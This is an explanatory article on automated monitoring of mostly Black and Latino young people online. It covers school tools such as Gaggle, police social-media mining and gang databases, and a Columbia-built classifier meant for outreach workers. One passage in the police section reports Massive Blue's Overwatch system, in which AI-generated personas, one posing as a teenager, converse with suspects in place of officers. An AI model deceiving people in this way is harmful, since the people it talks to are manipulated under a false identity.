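# Automated monitoring of minority youth online: policing, violence prevention and the risks of surveillance

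## Who watches young people's posts, and how the tools work

Automated monitoring of young people online means using software to collect or scan what they write and to flag messages or people for someone's attention when something looks dangerous. In the United States, police departments, schools, private contractors and violence-prevention groups all do it. They look for threats of shootings and for disputes between gangs, and schools also look for signs of suicide and self-harm. School purchases of these services have risen every year since 2013, according to *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025), and the laptops that schools handed out during the Covid-19 pandemic widened the market. In many programmes aimed at street violence, most of the young people flagged are Black or Latino. Supporters say the monitoring saves lives. Some critics want it to stop,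 while others would accept it only from social workers and from outreach workers, who are often former gang members and mediate disputes before they turn violent.

### The path of an alert

In August 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee teased her in an online chat for looking Mexican, which she is not. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." She was arrested before the morning was over. The case, which Lurye (2025) reconstructed for the Associated Press in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, shows the six steps that most alerts go through.

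The girl's messages were collected automatically, without anyone having to suspect her of anything. The chat function was part of her school email account, and her school used Gaggle, a company that monitors pupils' accounts. Bryan and Lurye (2025) explain in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* that Gaggle scans what pupils write or search on school-issued devices 24 hours a day, and on their own devices whenever they log in to a school account.

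In the next step, scoring, Gaggle's machine-learning model checks the text for indicators of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence. If it finds a match, it sends a screenshot to the company's human reviewers, who judge whether the problem might be serious. This third step, human review, depends heavily on how much of a conversation the reviewer sees. *‘You can blame Gov. Bill Lee’* (Wadhwani, 2024) reports that the teasing that explained the girl's remark was in the same group chat, and that her mother later obtained the full transcript.

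If the reviewers confirm the concern, the company sends the alert to the school. If danger seems imminent, it calls school officials, and in rare cases when no one answers, it may ask the police to do a welfare check.

In this case, state law largely determined the fifth step, action. A 2023 Tennessee statute requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. According to the family's lawsuit, staff at a juvenile detention centre strip-searched the girl, and her parents could not see her for more than 24 hours. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". The school board argued in court that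 the law required it to suspend the girl and call the police whether or not the threat was serious. Judge Aleta Trauger, who let the lawsuit go forward in November 2024, wrote that this reading "leads to absurdity", according to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. The harsh treatment came from the statute and the people applying it, but they might never have seen the joke without the software.

Finally, Gaggle saves a screenshot of whatever set off each alert. When reporters asked the school district of Vancouver, Washington, what kinds of content the software flagged, the district accidentally sent them links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the links could open without a password. Gaggle has since begun requiring people to log in to a Gaggle account to view screenshots after 72 hours. Schools may also keep their own note that a pupil came up in an alert. *Social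 Media Monitoring in K-12 Schools*, published around 2019 by the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, warned that many jurisdictions had no policy on how long such notes last or who may use them, even after the school has cleared the pupil.

### Who runs the monitoring, and what they can see

School account monitoring, the kind that caught the Tennessee message, intrudes most on private writing. Roughly 1,500 districts use Gaggle to track about six million students, and its competitors include GoGuardian, Securly, Bark and Lightspeed. These products can capture text that students never share. At a Florida arts school that piloted Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer, then deleted it. According to another student, who interviewed the teacher for the school newspaper, staff took the two away about five minutes later.

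O'Daffer and her co-authors read the websites of 14 companies in this market in the first half of 2024. Twelve advertised round-the-clock monitoring in and out of school, five covered at least some activity on students' own phones and computers, and six covered at least some on personal accounts. Six reported having a team of human reviewers. O'Daffer and colleagues count Gaggle among the companies without one, but Bryan and Lurye's reporting contradicts this, and a company's website is a weak guide to what its staff do. The researchers also point out that pupils whose only computer comes from the school, often those from poorer families, are monitored more than classmates who own a laptop.

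Some school districts hire companies to scan public social media posts for threats. When Orange County Schools in North Carolina hired Social Sentinel in 2018, officials said the company had no list of student names and could not review private content, according to WUNC's *Orange County Schools Hires Firm To Monitor Social Media For Threats* (2018). Chicago's school district hired the Canadian firm Safer Schools Together in 2022, for up to $161,400 over 13 months. The firm searches for references to the district and its schools, and does not "friend" or follow students. Its reviewers pass worrying posts to district staff, who try to work out who wrote them, since many accounts carry no real name. The district's safety chief, Jadine Chou, said in Chalkbeat's *Chicago Public Schools is monitoring students’ social media for ‘worrisome behavior’* that police would be involved only for imminent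 threats, such as a gun in a video.

An earlier Chicago programme, Connect and Redirect to Respect, had involved the police more directly. From 2015 district analysts ran keyword searches over public profiles and referred students for what the district called interventions. According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's evaluation, *Connect and Redirect to Respect* (2019), a school safety manager handled low-level cases, and a police team specialising in gangs and schools joined when there was a weapon or an imminent and serious risk. ProPublica's *Chicago Public Schools Monitored Social Media for Signs of Violence, Gang Membership* (2019) describes a case in which the police team got involved although no violence was imminent. In January 2017 an analyst read a Roosevelt High School student's Facebook profile and began to suspect that he might be in a gang. An officer from the team came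 to the school and asked the student for the names of gang members he knew. He refused, and a written report recorded his short answers. Of the 349 students whom the Crime Lab counted as social media referrals, 85.4 percent were Black, compared with 77.8 percent of those whom staff referred in the traditional way and 47.1 percent of students who had no intervention.

Police departments also monitor social media themselves. Chicago's police department spent nearly $1.5 million between 2014 and 2018 on Dunami, a program for mining social media that the city's schools also used on students' conversations, according to WTTW's *Records* (2019). New York law requires the city's police department, the NYPD, to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses. The NYPD's *Social Network Analysis Tools* (2026) names two suppliers, ShadowDragon and Voyager Labs, whose products process publicly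 viewable information from social networks for investigations and "public safety concerns". Whether that information is really public can be disputed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Voyager Labs in January 2023, alleging that the firm had created thousands of fake accounts to copy data from more than 600,000 users. Voyager denied the allegation, Criminal Legal News reported.

Officers can see more than the public does if a young person accepts them as a friend under a false name. The same New York disclosures in February 2026 also listed NTREPID, whose product lets officers create and run dozens of fake accounts, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2026), a group that campaigns against such tools. Another company, Massive Blue, sells police a system called Overwatch, which uses AI-generated characters in place of officers to converse online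 with people suspected of anything from violent sex crimes to being vaguely defined "protesters", according to 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, an April 2025 investigation based on public records. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* describes one character, "Jason", as a shy bilingual teenager whose parents came from Ecuador. The company and its police customers have kept most of the system's workings secret.

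Other tools analyze the same public posts for outreach workers, who have no power to arrest. The best-known example is a classifier that researchers at Columbia University trained on posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago.

Platforms also scan posts themselves, including those shared only with friends, so a private post can lead to an arrest even when neither the school nor the local police are monitoring social media. A girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Her lawyer told Lurye that Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours.

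### Keyword lists, classifiers and language models

The oldest method uses a keyword list. Someone compiles words and phrases, and software flags any post that contains one. The method is inexpensive and easy to inspect, but it cannot tell a threat from basketball commentary, because the meaning of common words such as "shoot" and "bomb" depends on context. Operators can narrow the search by account or place, or have a person look for combinations of text and images that suggest a risk, as the analysts did in Chicago.

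A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a list. People label several thousand messages, say as "threat" or "no threat", and the program learns which patterns of words go with each label. It then gives each new message a score. The operator sets a threshold, and every message scoring above it becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also flags more jokes. Classifiers pick up somewhat more context than lists, but they recognise only patterns like those in their training examples, and teenagers' slang changes quickly. Chicago's first programme initially used software to flag posts, and Chou later told Chalkbeat that it had missed many of the situations that most worried the district.

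Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of general text. A user can tell such a model in ordinary words what to look for, and the model can take in a whole conversation, summarise it or write a reply. It can therefore process emails, searches and direct messages together, if a school grants access. Police also use AI to work through their backlog of digital evidence. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, reports that by June 2026 departments were increasingly using it to sort and search social media records alongside jail calls, body-camera footage and case files. Another AI tool, Overwatch, writes to suspects as well as reading what they write.

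Buyers often cannot tell which generation of software a company is selling, which matters because different methods fail in different ways. Ten of the 14 school companies advertised "artificial intelligence" in 2024, but only two specified machine learning, two still listed keyword analysis, and four did not explain how they generate alerts.

### Counting the errors

Suppose software scans 100,000 messages, 100 of which contain a real threat. It catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless messages.

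| | Real threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| No alert | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real threats that the software catches, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7 percent. The other 999 alerts, more than nine in ten, are false alarms, even though the software classifies 99 percent of all messages correctly.

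The reason is the base rate, which is the share of scanned messages that are threats. Here it is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1 percent. If 1,000 of the messages were threats, software with the same error rates would produce 800 correct alerts and 990 false ones, and its precision would rise to about 45 percent. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing how rare threats are among the messages scanned.

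Schools can estimate precision by following up on alerts. Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts to be non-issues. Recall is much harder to estimate because someone would have to search the messages that raised no alert for missed threats.

Averages can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a family of dialects with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. For instance, "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. The Brennan Center researchers warned that monitoring tools tend to be less accurate for people who write in such a dialect or in a language other than English, and human reviewers from outside the group also misread such posts more often.

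### From a post to a prediction

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast crime. Place-based systems use the times and locations of recorded crimes to estimate which blocks are most at risk in the coming hours or days, so that police can send patrols there. Person-based systems rank individuals by how likely they are to commit or suffer violence, typically based on their arrests and their ties to other people on file.

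A teenager's post is more useful for building a file on a person than for mapping burglaries. A photograph or tag links the writer to friends, and software such as Dunami, which the FBI has reportedly used to find "networks of association", charts those links. An analyst may interpret a hand sign or nickname as a sign of gang membership, and police may record that interpretation in a gang database, a list of supposed members to which people can often be added without a conviction. Anyone who later ranks people by risk can treat the label as fact, long after the post has disappeared. The NYPD says that it does not use the features of Voyager Labs' software "that would be described as predictive of future criminality". Schools use a milder form of scoring, and four of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied give individual students a "wellness" or "risk" score.

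Critics of police scanning often compare it to stop-and-frisk, in which officers stop people on the street on reasonable suspicion of a crime and pat them down for weapons. New York's police made hundreds of thousands of these stops a year around 2011, mostly of Black and Latino people, and in 2013 a federal judge ruled that the way the department conducted them was unconstitutional. S.T.O.P. argued in 2023 that the department was using social media tools as a digital form of the same practice. Unlike a street stop, scanning can happen without the teenager knowing.

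## The case for monitoring by police and school security

Police leaders who defend monitoring present it as the opposite of stop-and-frisk. They say that instead of searching hundreds of thousands of people, officers can concentrate on the few who are likely to shoot someone. New York's police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, called this "a data-driven, scalpel approach" in January 2026 (NYC Mayor's Office transcript, *Mayor Mamdani and Commissioner Tisch Announces Safest Year Ever for Gun Violence*, 2026).

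Supporters of monitoring argue that a few small groups of young people commit a large share of shootings, and that their quarrels now often start or grow online, in posts that anyone can read. Most of the people they shoot are also young, and Black or Latino. Supporters conclude that if police and schools choose not to monitor these posts, some of those young people will die when someone might have saved them.

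### Small crews, many shootings

In 2012 Ray Kelly, then New York's police commissioner, noticed that young people the department knew little about were committing a significant share of the city's crime. They were younger and more loosely organised than the people in its gang database, Kelly recalled in WNYC's *Takedown in the Bronx* (2018), a radio series about a mass arrest. Many belonged to crews, groups of friends tied to a block or a housing project. Kelly launched Operation Crew Cut, which doubled the number of gang investigators, and they began following crews on social media. By 2018 police attributed about 30 percent of the city's murders and 40 percent of its shootings to gangs and crews, though these figures depend on whom the department counts as a member.

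Street stops were falling over the same period, from almost 700,000 a year to about 200,000 in 2013. Police turned increasingly to the "gang takedown", in which they arrest many members of a crew at once, usually after a long investigation. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the criminologist Aaron Chalfin argued that takedowns cast "a much smaller net" than stop-and-frisk. Between April 2016 and April 2018 the police carried out 117 takedowns and arrested 1,429 people. But arrest counts understate how many people police watch, because following a crew online also means reading posts by friends who are never charged.

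### Insults with an audience

In *Internet banging*, Patton, Eschmann and Butler (2013) used the title phrase to name the online side of these feuds, in which gang members and neighbourhood factions traded insults, dares and threats on sites such as Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, sometimes with deadly results. Newspapers had described young people advertising their gang, boasting about a recent fight or murder, and sharing information about rivals. Patton and his colleagues argued that social media had taken over from hip hop as the place where young men in violent neighbourhoods won or lost a reputation for toughness.

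In one video analysed in the paper, a man confronted another over tweets about carrying a gun. He complained that the tweets made him look weak, then punched the other man repeatedly until his own friends told him to stop. He could repair the damage to his reputation by putting the film online. The paper also cited the killing of Lil JoJo, a young Chicago rapper who had tweeted his location beforehand.

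These examples show that online insults can lead to violence, but not how often they do. The paper was conceptual and relied on press reports and videos. It acknowledged that people who would have fought anyway might just have gained internet access. It also warned that newcomers and "wannabes" boast of crimes they did not commit, and that others sometimes take such posts as real threats. False boasts are poor evidence of crime, but they are still worth noticing because they can get the person who posted them shot.

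Patton, a social work researcher, later emphasized young people's surroundings more. Patton told the Social Work Podcast (2018) that everyone uses social media to express themselves and talk with friends, but some do it where violence is part of daily life. Patton, Stevens and colleagues (2020) interviewed 33 Black and Latino boys and men for *You Set Me Up* to learn how online disputes turn into violence offline.

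School staff in Chicago also linked fights to social media. While evaluating the district's Connect and Redirect to Respect programme, the University of Chicago Crime Lab interviewed 26 staff from 18 schools, including principals, deans and safety managers. They said that serious conflicts frequently started online, typically as small insults that grew into accusations and threats, then physical confrontations. One dean said that "the majority of the stuff" the school had been dealing with came from social media and the way students responded to it.

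Three quarters of interviewees said their schools already monitored social media informally. Three in five mentioned staff who looked at students' pages at night or over the weekend so they could deal with trouble during the school week. Facebook caused the most problems, but staff also named Snapchat, YouTube and Yik Yak, and struggled to keep up with new platforms. The programme's supporters took this to mean that Chicago was choosing between teachers searching on their own and specialists doing it in a coordinated way. However, the evidence consists of interviewees' impressions rather than a count of fights, and some of the schools were taking part in the programme.

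Supporters also say that analysts can find much of this material without entering anyone's private account. People who insult someone to damage their reputation need an audience, so they have a reason to post where rivals will see it. An analyst searching public profiles reads only what those rivals can read. This defence does not cover officers who befriend teenagers online under a false name.

### The cost of not looking

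In 2013 Kelly said that proactive policing, including attention to "the new battleground of social media", had saved lives, mostly those of "young minority men". More recently, Tisch described violence among children as a problem the city has yet to solve. New York recorded 856 shooting victims in 2025, 22 percent fewer than in 2024, but the share under 18 rose by five percentage points to 14 percent, an increase from about 100 children to roughly 120. Under-18s also made up 18 percent of the shooters. Both shares were the highest since the department began tracking them in 2018.

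Two families on the same floor of a Bronx apartment building lost sons before police moved against the crews blamed for the deaths. Alexander Walters Jr., 16, died in 2012 after being stabbed in a fight on his way home from school. In October 2013, his friend Donville Simpson was shot dead in the courtyard of a housing project while out celebrating his 17th birthday. In April 2016, about 700 officers went looking for 120 alleged members of two rival crews. WNYC found that before the takedown, nobody had been charged with six of the eight murders that prosecutors blamed on the crews.

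A crew member eventually pleaded guilty to shooting Simpson and received 23 years in prison, which Simpson's mother called "a little justice". Prosecutors blamed the same crew for Walters's death but did not identify who stabbed him. Shootings in the two precincts where the crews were based fell over the next two years, although gang violence pushed up homicides in the Bronx as a whole in 2018. At one defendant's sentencing, a prosecutor told the court that the gang's violence "doesn't just exist on Facebook. It's real", and described how a 16-year-old girl waiting for a bus had been among the wounded.

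Much of the progress on the unsolved murders came from the threat of long sentences, which persuades some defendants to cooperate when other witnesses will not talk. Social media posts can also provide evidence when witnesses stay silent. In a 2026 case, the Bronx District Attorney's Office charged a man over a June 2025 shooting that no camera had recorded, after he allegedly took credit for it on social media. Such posts need to be supported by other evidence, since people also claim crimes they did not commit.

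### The Harlem raid

At six in the morning on 4 June 2014, hundreds of officers entered the Grant and Manhattanville Houses, two public housing projects in West Harlem, with helicopters overhead. *Harlem housing complex raids lead to more than 100 gang indictments* (Sager, 2014) linked the raid to Operation Crew Cut. Prosecutors had indicted 103 people, aged 15 to 30, as members of three crews. According to JJIE, a news site that covers juvenile justice, police arrested 40 of them that morning, 39 were already in custody, and the rest were still at large.

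DNAinfo (2014) reported that the 145 counts concerned two murders, 19 non-fatal shootings and about 50 incidents in which shots hit nobody. Manhattan's district attorney, Cyrus Vance Jr., said the crews were young people defending territory and avenging friends, not sophisticated drug gangs. Investigators and prosecutors had reviewed more than 40,000 jail phone calls, hundreds of hours of surveillance video and more than a million social media pages over about four years, Vance said in the Los Angeles Times' *Police charge 103 in Harlem sweep of gangs involved in turf war* (2014). He credited people with this work, not scanning software, so the case is better evidence for the value of people reading posts than for automated alerts.

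The investigators had found much of what they wanted on Facebook. In September 2011 a gunman killed 18-year-old Tayshana Murphy, a basketball star, a few feet from her apartment in the Grant Houses. According to the indictment, a member of one crew bragged about the killing that month in a message to a rival, who answered with a threat to kill. Other defendants mocked Murphy's death in posts. Supporters of monitoring want police to see this kind of exchange because it can show that one killing may lead to another.

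Officials presented the raid as one success among many. Vance told the Amsterdam News (2014) that prosecutors and police had dismantled 16 Manhattan gangs since 2010. *Residents Concerned About 'Collateral Damage' to Harlem Youth in Gang Sweep* (Mays, 2014) found that many residents were relieved, but some feared that the police had swept up teenagers on the edge of the crews who had given in to peer pressure. Ninety-three of the 103 defendants pleaded guilty. Truthout's *Gangbusters* attributed many of those pleas to conspiracy charges, which exposed defendants to very long sentences for acts they might not have committed themselves.

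Independent research supports part of what the police say. In *Can Precision Policing Reduce Gun Violence?*, Chalfin, LaForest and Kaplan (2021) found that takedowns across New York significantly reduced lethal violence. But takedowns combine surveillance with mass arrests, so this result does not show how much reading posts contributed.

Threats were visible on Facebook in 2011, but the feud continued until 2014. Tayshana Murphy's father, Taylonn, and Derrick Haynes, whose brother was the feud's first homicide victim, had been trying to end it. With the mother of one of the men convicted of killing Tayshana, they had brokered several months of uneasy peace. They had also spent the year before the raid asking politicians, police officers, Columbia University officials and nonprofits to help calm the young people in the two projects. "We asked the city for help and we got a raid," Taylonn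 Murphy told JJIE. The two men had wanted basketball courts on the street between the projects and a community centre in an empty beauty salon.

Police had already acted before the raid. Courts had convicted two men of Tayshana Murphy's murder, and more than a third of the people indicted were in custody. Investigators had a chance to warn someone or send a mediator only if they saw the 2011 threats as they appeared, rather than years later while assembling the case. But a long conspiracy investigation gives detectives a reason to keep collecting evidence, even when stepping in early might prevent the next shooting. The day before the raid, Vance had told a conference that the office's way of working was failing young people.

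In April 2015 the journalist Rose Hackman asked in the Guardian whether online surveillance had replaced stop-and-frisk. She examined police lists of gangs and "cliques" and officers' use of fake online identities.

### The gang database today

New York's police now put more emphasis on preventing retaliation. After a shooting, the department can look up whether the victim is in its gang database, who the rival groups are and where they are based, then send officers there before anyone takes revenge. The department gave this reasoning in Courthouse News' *Civil rights groups blast NYPD gang database as racist, arbitrary* (2025), in response to a lawsuit alleging that 99 percent of the people listed are Black or Latino. It said that a listing was not grounds for a stop or an arrest and did not appear in a person's criminal history, and that it did not share the information with employers,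 schools, landlords or civil immigration authorities.

This use partly answers the criticism of the Harlem raid, because its purpose is to stop the next shooting, not to build a case over several years. But the same records support mass arrests. In April 2025 Tisch said the database had helped to indict 16 people over gang-related shootings, and attacked a proposal to abolish it, as City & State's *Tisch touts NYPD gang database as NYC council considers shutting it down* (2025) reported. The next month she told the council that the department would be willing to improve the database, but that ending it would make the city less safe, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Defense of NYPD's criminal group database* (2025).

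Tisch repeated the defence in January 2026, saying that the database had "helped drive our gun violence down" and contributed to the previous year's 70 takedowns, in which detectives arrested 390 people. New York had 688 shooting incidents in 2025, the fewest on record and 24 percent fewer than in 2024. That decline fits Tisch's account, but the department had also put thousands of additional officers on foot patrol in the most violent areas, so the citywide totals do not show how much of the decline, if any, was due to the database.

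The Marshall Project (2026) reported in June that Tisch, the database's chief defender, was still praising it, by then for predicting where crime would concentrate. She remains in office, and in October Mayor Zohran Mamdani said there were "no plans" to remove her, despite growing calls from his own political base (Chayes, 2026).

### Help before punishment

School officials describe a gentler approach, in which an alert leads to a conversation. Jadine Chou, Chicago's school safety chief, has promised to reserve the police for imminent threats. Even when the earlier programme sent in its police team, the officers typically began by telling students that they were not in trouble and had done nothing wrong. The officers then tried to understand the dispute and discourage retaliation. Afterwards the district could refer the student to group or individual support, and a safety manager would check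 in regularly. The aim was to make suspension, expulsion or arrest unnecessary.

The University of Chicago Crime Lab reported that the officers did not use these conversations for prosecutions, but that if a conversation warranted it, they would typically step aside and bring in other officers to investigate. A student who believed the officers' opening promise could therefore say something that led to a criminal investigation.

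The Crime Lab also suggested that monitoring might find students who "fly under the radar" because their records show no sign of gang activity. Its figures only partly support this. Students referred because of social media were more likely to have been arrested before (42.4 percent) than those referred by staff (27 percent) or those who had no intervention (5.3 percent). But more than half of the students referred because of social media had never been arrested, and some of them might have received no help otherwise.

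Companies that sell school software extend the argument to suicide and self-harm. A pupil who writes about self-harm in a school document at night may not have told any adult, and an alert could prompt a counsellor to speak to them the next morning. Gaggle's chief executive made a similar argument about the Tennessee girl's message.

An early warning can be useful even if nobody charges the child. Speaking alongside Tisch in January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, described how the state's red flag law works when someone threatens a classmate or shows signs of self-harm. Teachers and others come forward, and the authorities check whether the person has access to guns and remove any they find. Hochul was talking about warnings from people, but a software alert could start the same process.

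## The case for tools run by social workers and outreach workers

In Chicago, a supportive talk between a police team and a student could still lead to a criminal investigation. Outreach groups and some social work researchers want to rule that out. They agree with the police that software could help find dangerous online disputes, but they want the alerts to go to people without arrest powers who can calm a dispute or arrange counselling.

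Their reasoning comes from public health. Gary Slutkin, the doctor who founded the violence-prevention organisation Cure Violence, argues that violence spreads from person to person like an epidemic, so stopping one act of revenge may prevent several more. Patton, McGregor and Slutkin (2018), in *Youth Gun Violence Prevention in a Digital Age*, noted that researchers had had some success tracking influenza and Zika through social media data, and proposed looking for signs of coming gun violence in a similar way.

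Desmond Patton has done the most to turn this idea into software. His research group, SAFELab, built its tools at Columbia University and moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 2022.

### A phone call in place of an arrest

Patton described the original plan in an early interview with Vice. Software would detect a tense exchange between two young men on Twitter and send an alert to a social worker's phone. The social worker would then call one of the men and invite him in for a talk.

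Outreach workers in Chicago had asked the researchers for a system of this kind, according to Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*. The workers were already searching social media by hand, but a neighbourhood produces far more posts in a day than a few people can read. They also had little time to act. Patton, Rambow and colleagues (2018), in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth*, found that aggressive posts became more common in the two days after someone wrote about a loss.

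Patton's main example is Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old member of a Chicago gang. In spring 2014, after police allegedly killed one of her friends, she wrote on Twitter about unbearable pain. Within two weeks, someone shot her dead three blocks from her home. Patton told Vice that an algorithm could have picked out that message so that somebody could offer her support. Patton did not know whether she would have accepted it, but said a social worker should try anyway.

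A mistaken alert is also likely to do less harm if it goes to an outreach worker than if it goes to a detective. An outreach worker who takes a song lyric for a threat will usually just make an unnecessary phone call, while the same mistake by a detective may lead to an entry in a gang database. With this in mind, Blandfort and colleagues had at least four people read each post and treated it as relevant if even one of them marked it. They chose this rule because social workers would check the results and a stricter one might miss something important. Even a friendly call has a drawback, though, because it tells a young person that someone has been watching.

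People can also do this work without an algorithm. In a New York programme called E-Responder, the Citizens Crime Commission trained 26 "credible messengers", outreach workers whom local young people have reason to trust, at five Cure Violence sites. During the pilot, these workers assessed 154 risky posts, such as direct threats and pictures of guns, and decided how to respond to each. Patton, McGregor and Slutkin thought the programme was well suited to working with researchers who could gather threatening posts automatically.

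### How the Columbia classifier works

Barnes posted more than 27,000 tweets between December 2011 and her death. She made threats, but she also wrote about friendships, relationships and mourning. *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016) started with about 800 tweets from her network, posted between her friend's death and a week after her own. Two young men from a violent Chicago neighbourhood explained what the tweets meant. Social work students sorted the tweets into 26 themes, which the team merged into three labels. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) extended the collection to 4,936 posts by Barnes, her most frequent contacts and similar users.

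| Label | What it covers | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Insults, threats, bragging, hypervigilance, challenges to authority | 329 | 7% |
| Loss | Distress, sadness, loneliness, death | 734 | 15% |
| Other | Friendships, relationships, drugs, happiness, general conversation | 3,873 | 78% |

The label "aggression" can cover boasting and defiance of authority as well as threats. That breadth may suit an outreach worker, who might want to talk to anyone who sounds angry or frightened, but it would make the label a poor reason for a police search.

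Two annotators read each of 3,000 posts and agreed almost perfectly on which were aggressive, with a kappa of 0.94 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). They applied the definition consistently, but they could still have misunderstood a writer in the same way.

The team had fewer than 5,000 labelled posts, too few to teach a program the local vocabulary, so they also collected about a million unlabelled posts from 279 users. They found 214 of these users by starting with the 14 people who communicated most with Barnes and following their contacts, and took the other 65 from her list of followers. The program Word2Vec then used the million posts to give each word a word vector, a list of 300 numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, so words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors.

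In these conversations "thirsty" could mean eager to act, sometimes eager to attack. The classifier recognised an aggressive post containing the word when it used vectors from the local posts, but not when it used vectors from Twitter at large. Chang and colleagues also tried vectors from 1.1 million tweets in African American English, and from 800,000 tweets by people in the same part of Chicago's South Side. Both did slightly worse overall than vectors that started out as random numbers. The young people's language evidently differed even from that of others who shared their dialect or lived in their part of the city, so an organisation elsewhere would probably have to collect its own posts and pay its own interpreters.

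The annotators also listed 29 words that they associated with aggression and 40 with loss. An algorithm spread these associations from each word to others that people used in similar ways, until every word in the vocabulary had a score for aggression and another for loss.

In an invented example, a young man writes that he has not slept since his cousin's funeral. The next day he replies to someone from another block, "say that when u outside". By itself, the reply could be a joke between friends, so the classifier also uses a weighted average of the word vectors from everything he has posted in the past 90 days. A post from *t* days ago has a weight of 2^(−*t*/22.5), so one from about three weeks ago counts half as much as one from today.

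Moods change faster than vocabulary, so to track emotion the classifier adds up the aggression and loss scores of the words he used in only the past two days. The funeral post would still fall within that period. If he mentions or retweets another user, the classifier also receives an average of all the collected posts involving both of them, which may help distinguish an old friend from an enemy.

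The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a program that passes small filters along a sentence to detect particular words and pairs of words. It combines the filters' output with the information about context and gives the post a score between 0 and 1 for aggression. A post that scores above a threshold gets the aggression label. Otherwise, a second network scores it for loss, and a post that passes neither threshold becomes "other". A post in which someone mourns a friend and threatens the killer can therefore receive only one label. Blandfort and colleagues built a version for posts with images that allows more than one label per post and adds a label for substance use.

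Adding context improved the results significantly, but the best version Chang and colleagues tested still missed more than half of the aggressive posts. They trained it on annotators' judgments of what people wrote, with no record of who later shot anyone. A high score therefore estimates how a careful reader would label the post and does not directly measure the chance of a shooting.

### Young people as interpreters

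The system depended on people who could explain the posts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) described how they recruited these people. The director of a Chicago violence-prevention organisation chose two young Black and Latino men who had left gangs and recently finished a prevention programme. Columbia's School of Social Work hired them as "domain experts", gave them tablets and keyboards, and had a social worker train them in Chicago.

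The two men did not at first think of what they knew as expertise, and left out facts that seemed obvious to them. The researchers had them go through tweets with outsiders to show them how much those readers missed. The two men then interpreted 185 posts, explaining that an emoji of clapping hands could refer to a shooting and that some writers called marijuana by the name of a dead rival as an insult. One post looked like a denial of involvement in a killing, but the men recognised it as lyrics by a Chicago rapper.

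Social work students used these explanations to label most of the other posts, following a procedure that SAFELab calls Contextual Analysis of Social Media, or CASM. A student first writes down what the post seems to mean at a glance, to expose any assumptions. The student then looks up unfamiliar words, emojis and hashtags, studies the author and the author's contacts, and checks whether the post refers to a recent event such as a funeral or an arrest. After considering how far the post has spread and how others have responded, the student compares the first reading with the later one and records the evidence for the final interpretation. When two students disagreed about a post, a domain expert or a specialist from the lab decided between them.

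This took a lot of work, as each student labelled only about 100 posts a week, but it produced better training data. SAFELab's *Publications* page summarises a 2020 experiment in which a classifier trained on CASM labels outperformed one trained on labels made without this close reading. The researchers then asked whether the improvement would help or harm gun violence prevention. The question was reasonable because police could also use a program that interpreted young people's language more accurately.

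Hiring insiders reduces misreading but doesn't eliminate it. The two experts sometimes interpreted the same post differently, and Frey and colleagues concluded that there may be no single right answer about what a post means. They also acknowledged that two people might not represent a whole community's knowledge. They had studied only Twitter, because privacy settings on Facebook and disappearing posts on Snapchat made those platforms harder to observe. Conflicts between gangs shift constantly, so a working tool would need paid local interpreters for as long as it ran.

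### Keeping the posts away from the police

SAFELab acknowledges in its *Ethics* statement that identifiable posts can be used to criminalise and imprison people of colour, and that its own methods could do harm in the wrong hands. The researchers encrypted the posts they collected and removed names. Before publishing an example, they changed its wording so that nobody could find the writer through a search. Blandfort and colleagues also excluded anyone whose account was private or became private during the study.

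Chang and colleagues offered the identification numbers of the tweets in their collection only to researchers who signed an agreement specifying how they would use them. Blandfort and colleagues did not release the posts they collected. They offered other scientists only the numerical features that their programs had extracted from the text and images.

The most important safeguard was Frey and colleagues' decision to share data and methods with community organisations and not with the police. They made this choice because some police practices, including social media surveillance, bring people of colour into disproportionate contact with officers and prisons. They also wanted to protect outreach work, which depends on residents trusting that talking to outreach workers will not lead to an arrest. Passing information to the police would put that trust at risk.

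This separation has limits, because Chang and colleagues left it to the prevention organisations to decide whether and when to involve the police. An alert could still lead to a police visit, for example if an outreach worker believed that someone was about to shoot. Some professionals may also be legally required to notify the authorities, a duty known as mandated reporting. Patton, McGregor and Slutkin warned doctors that misreading a patient's posts could trigger such reports unnecessarily.

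The agreements protected the collection of posts, but Chang and colleagues published their code online, where a police department or contractor could adapt it to posts it gathered itself.

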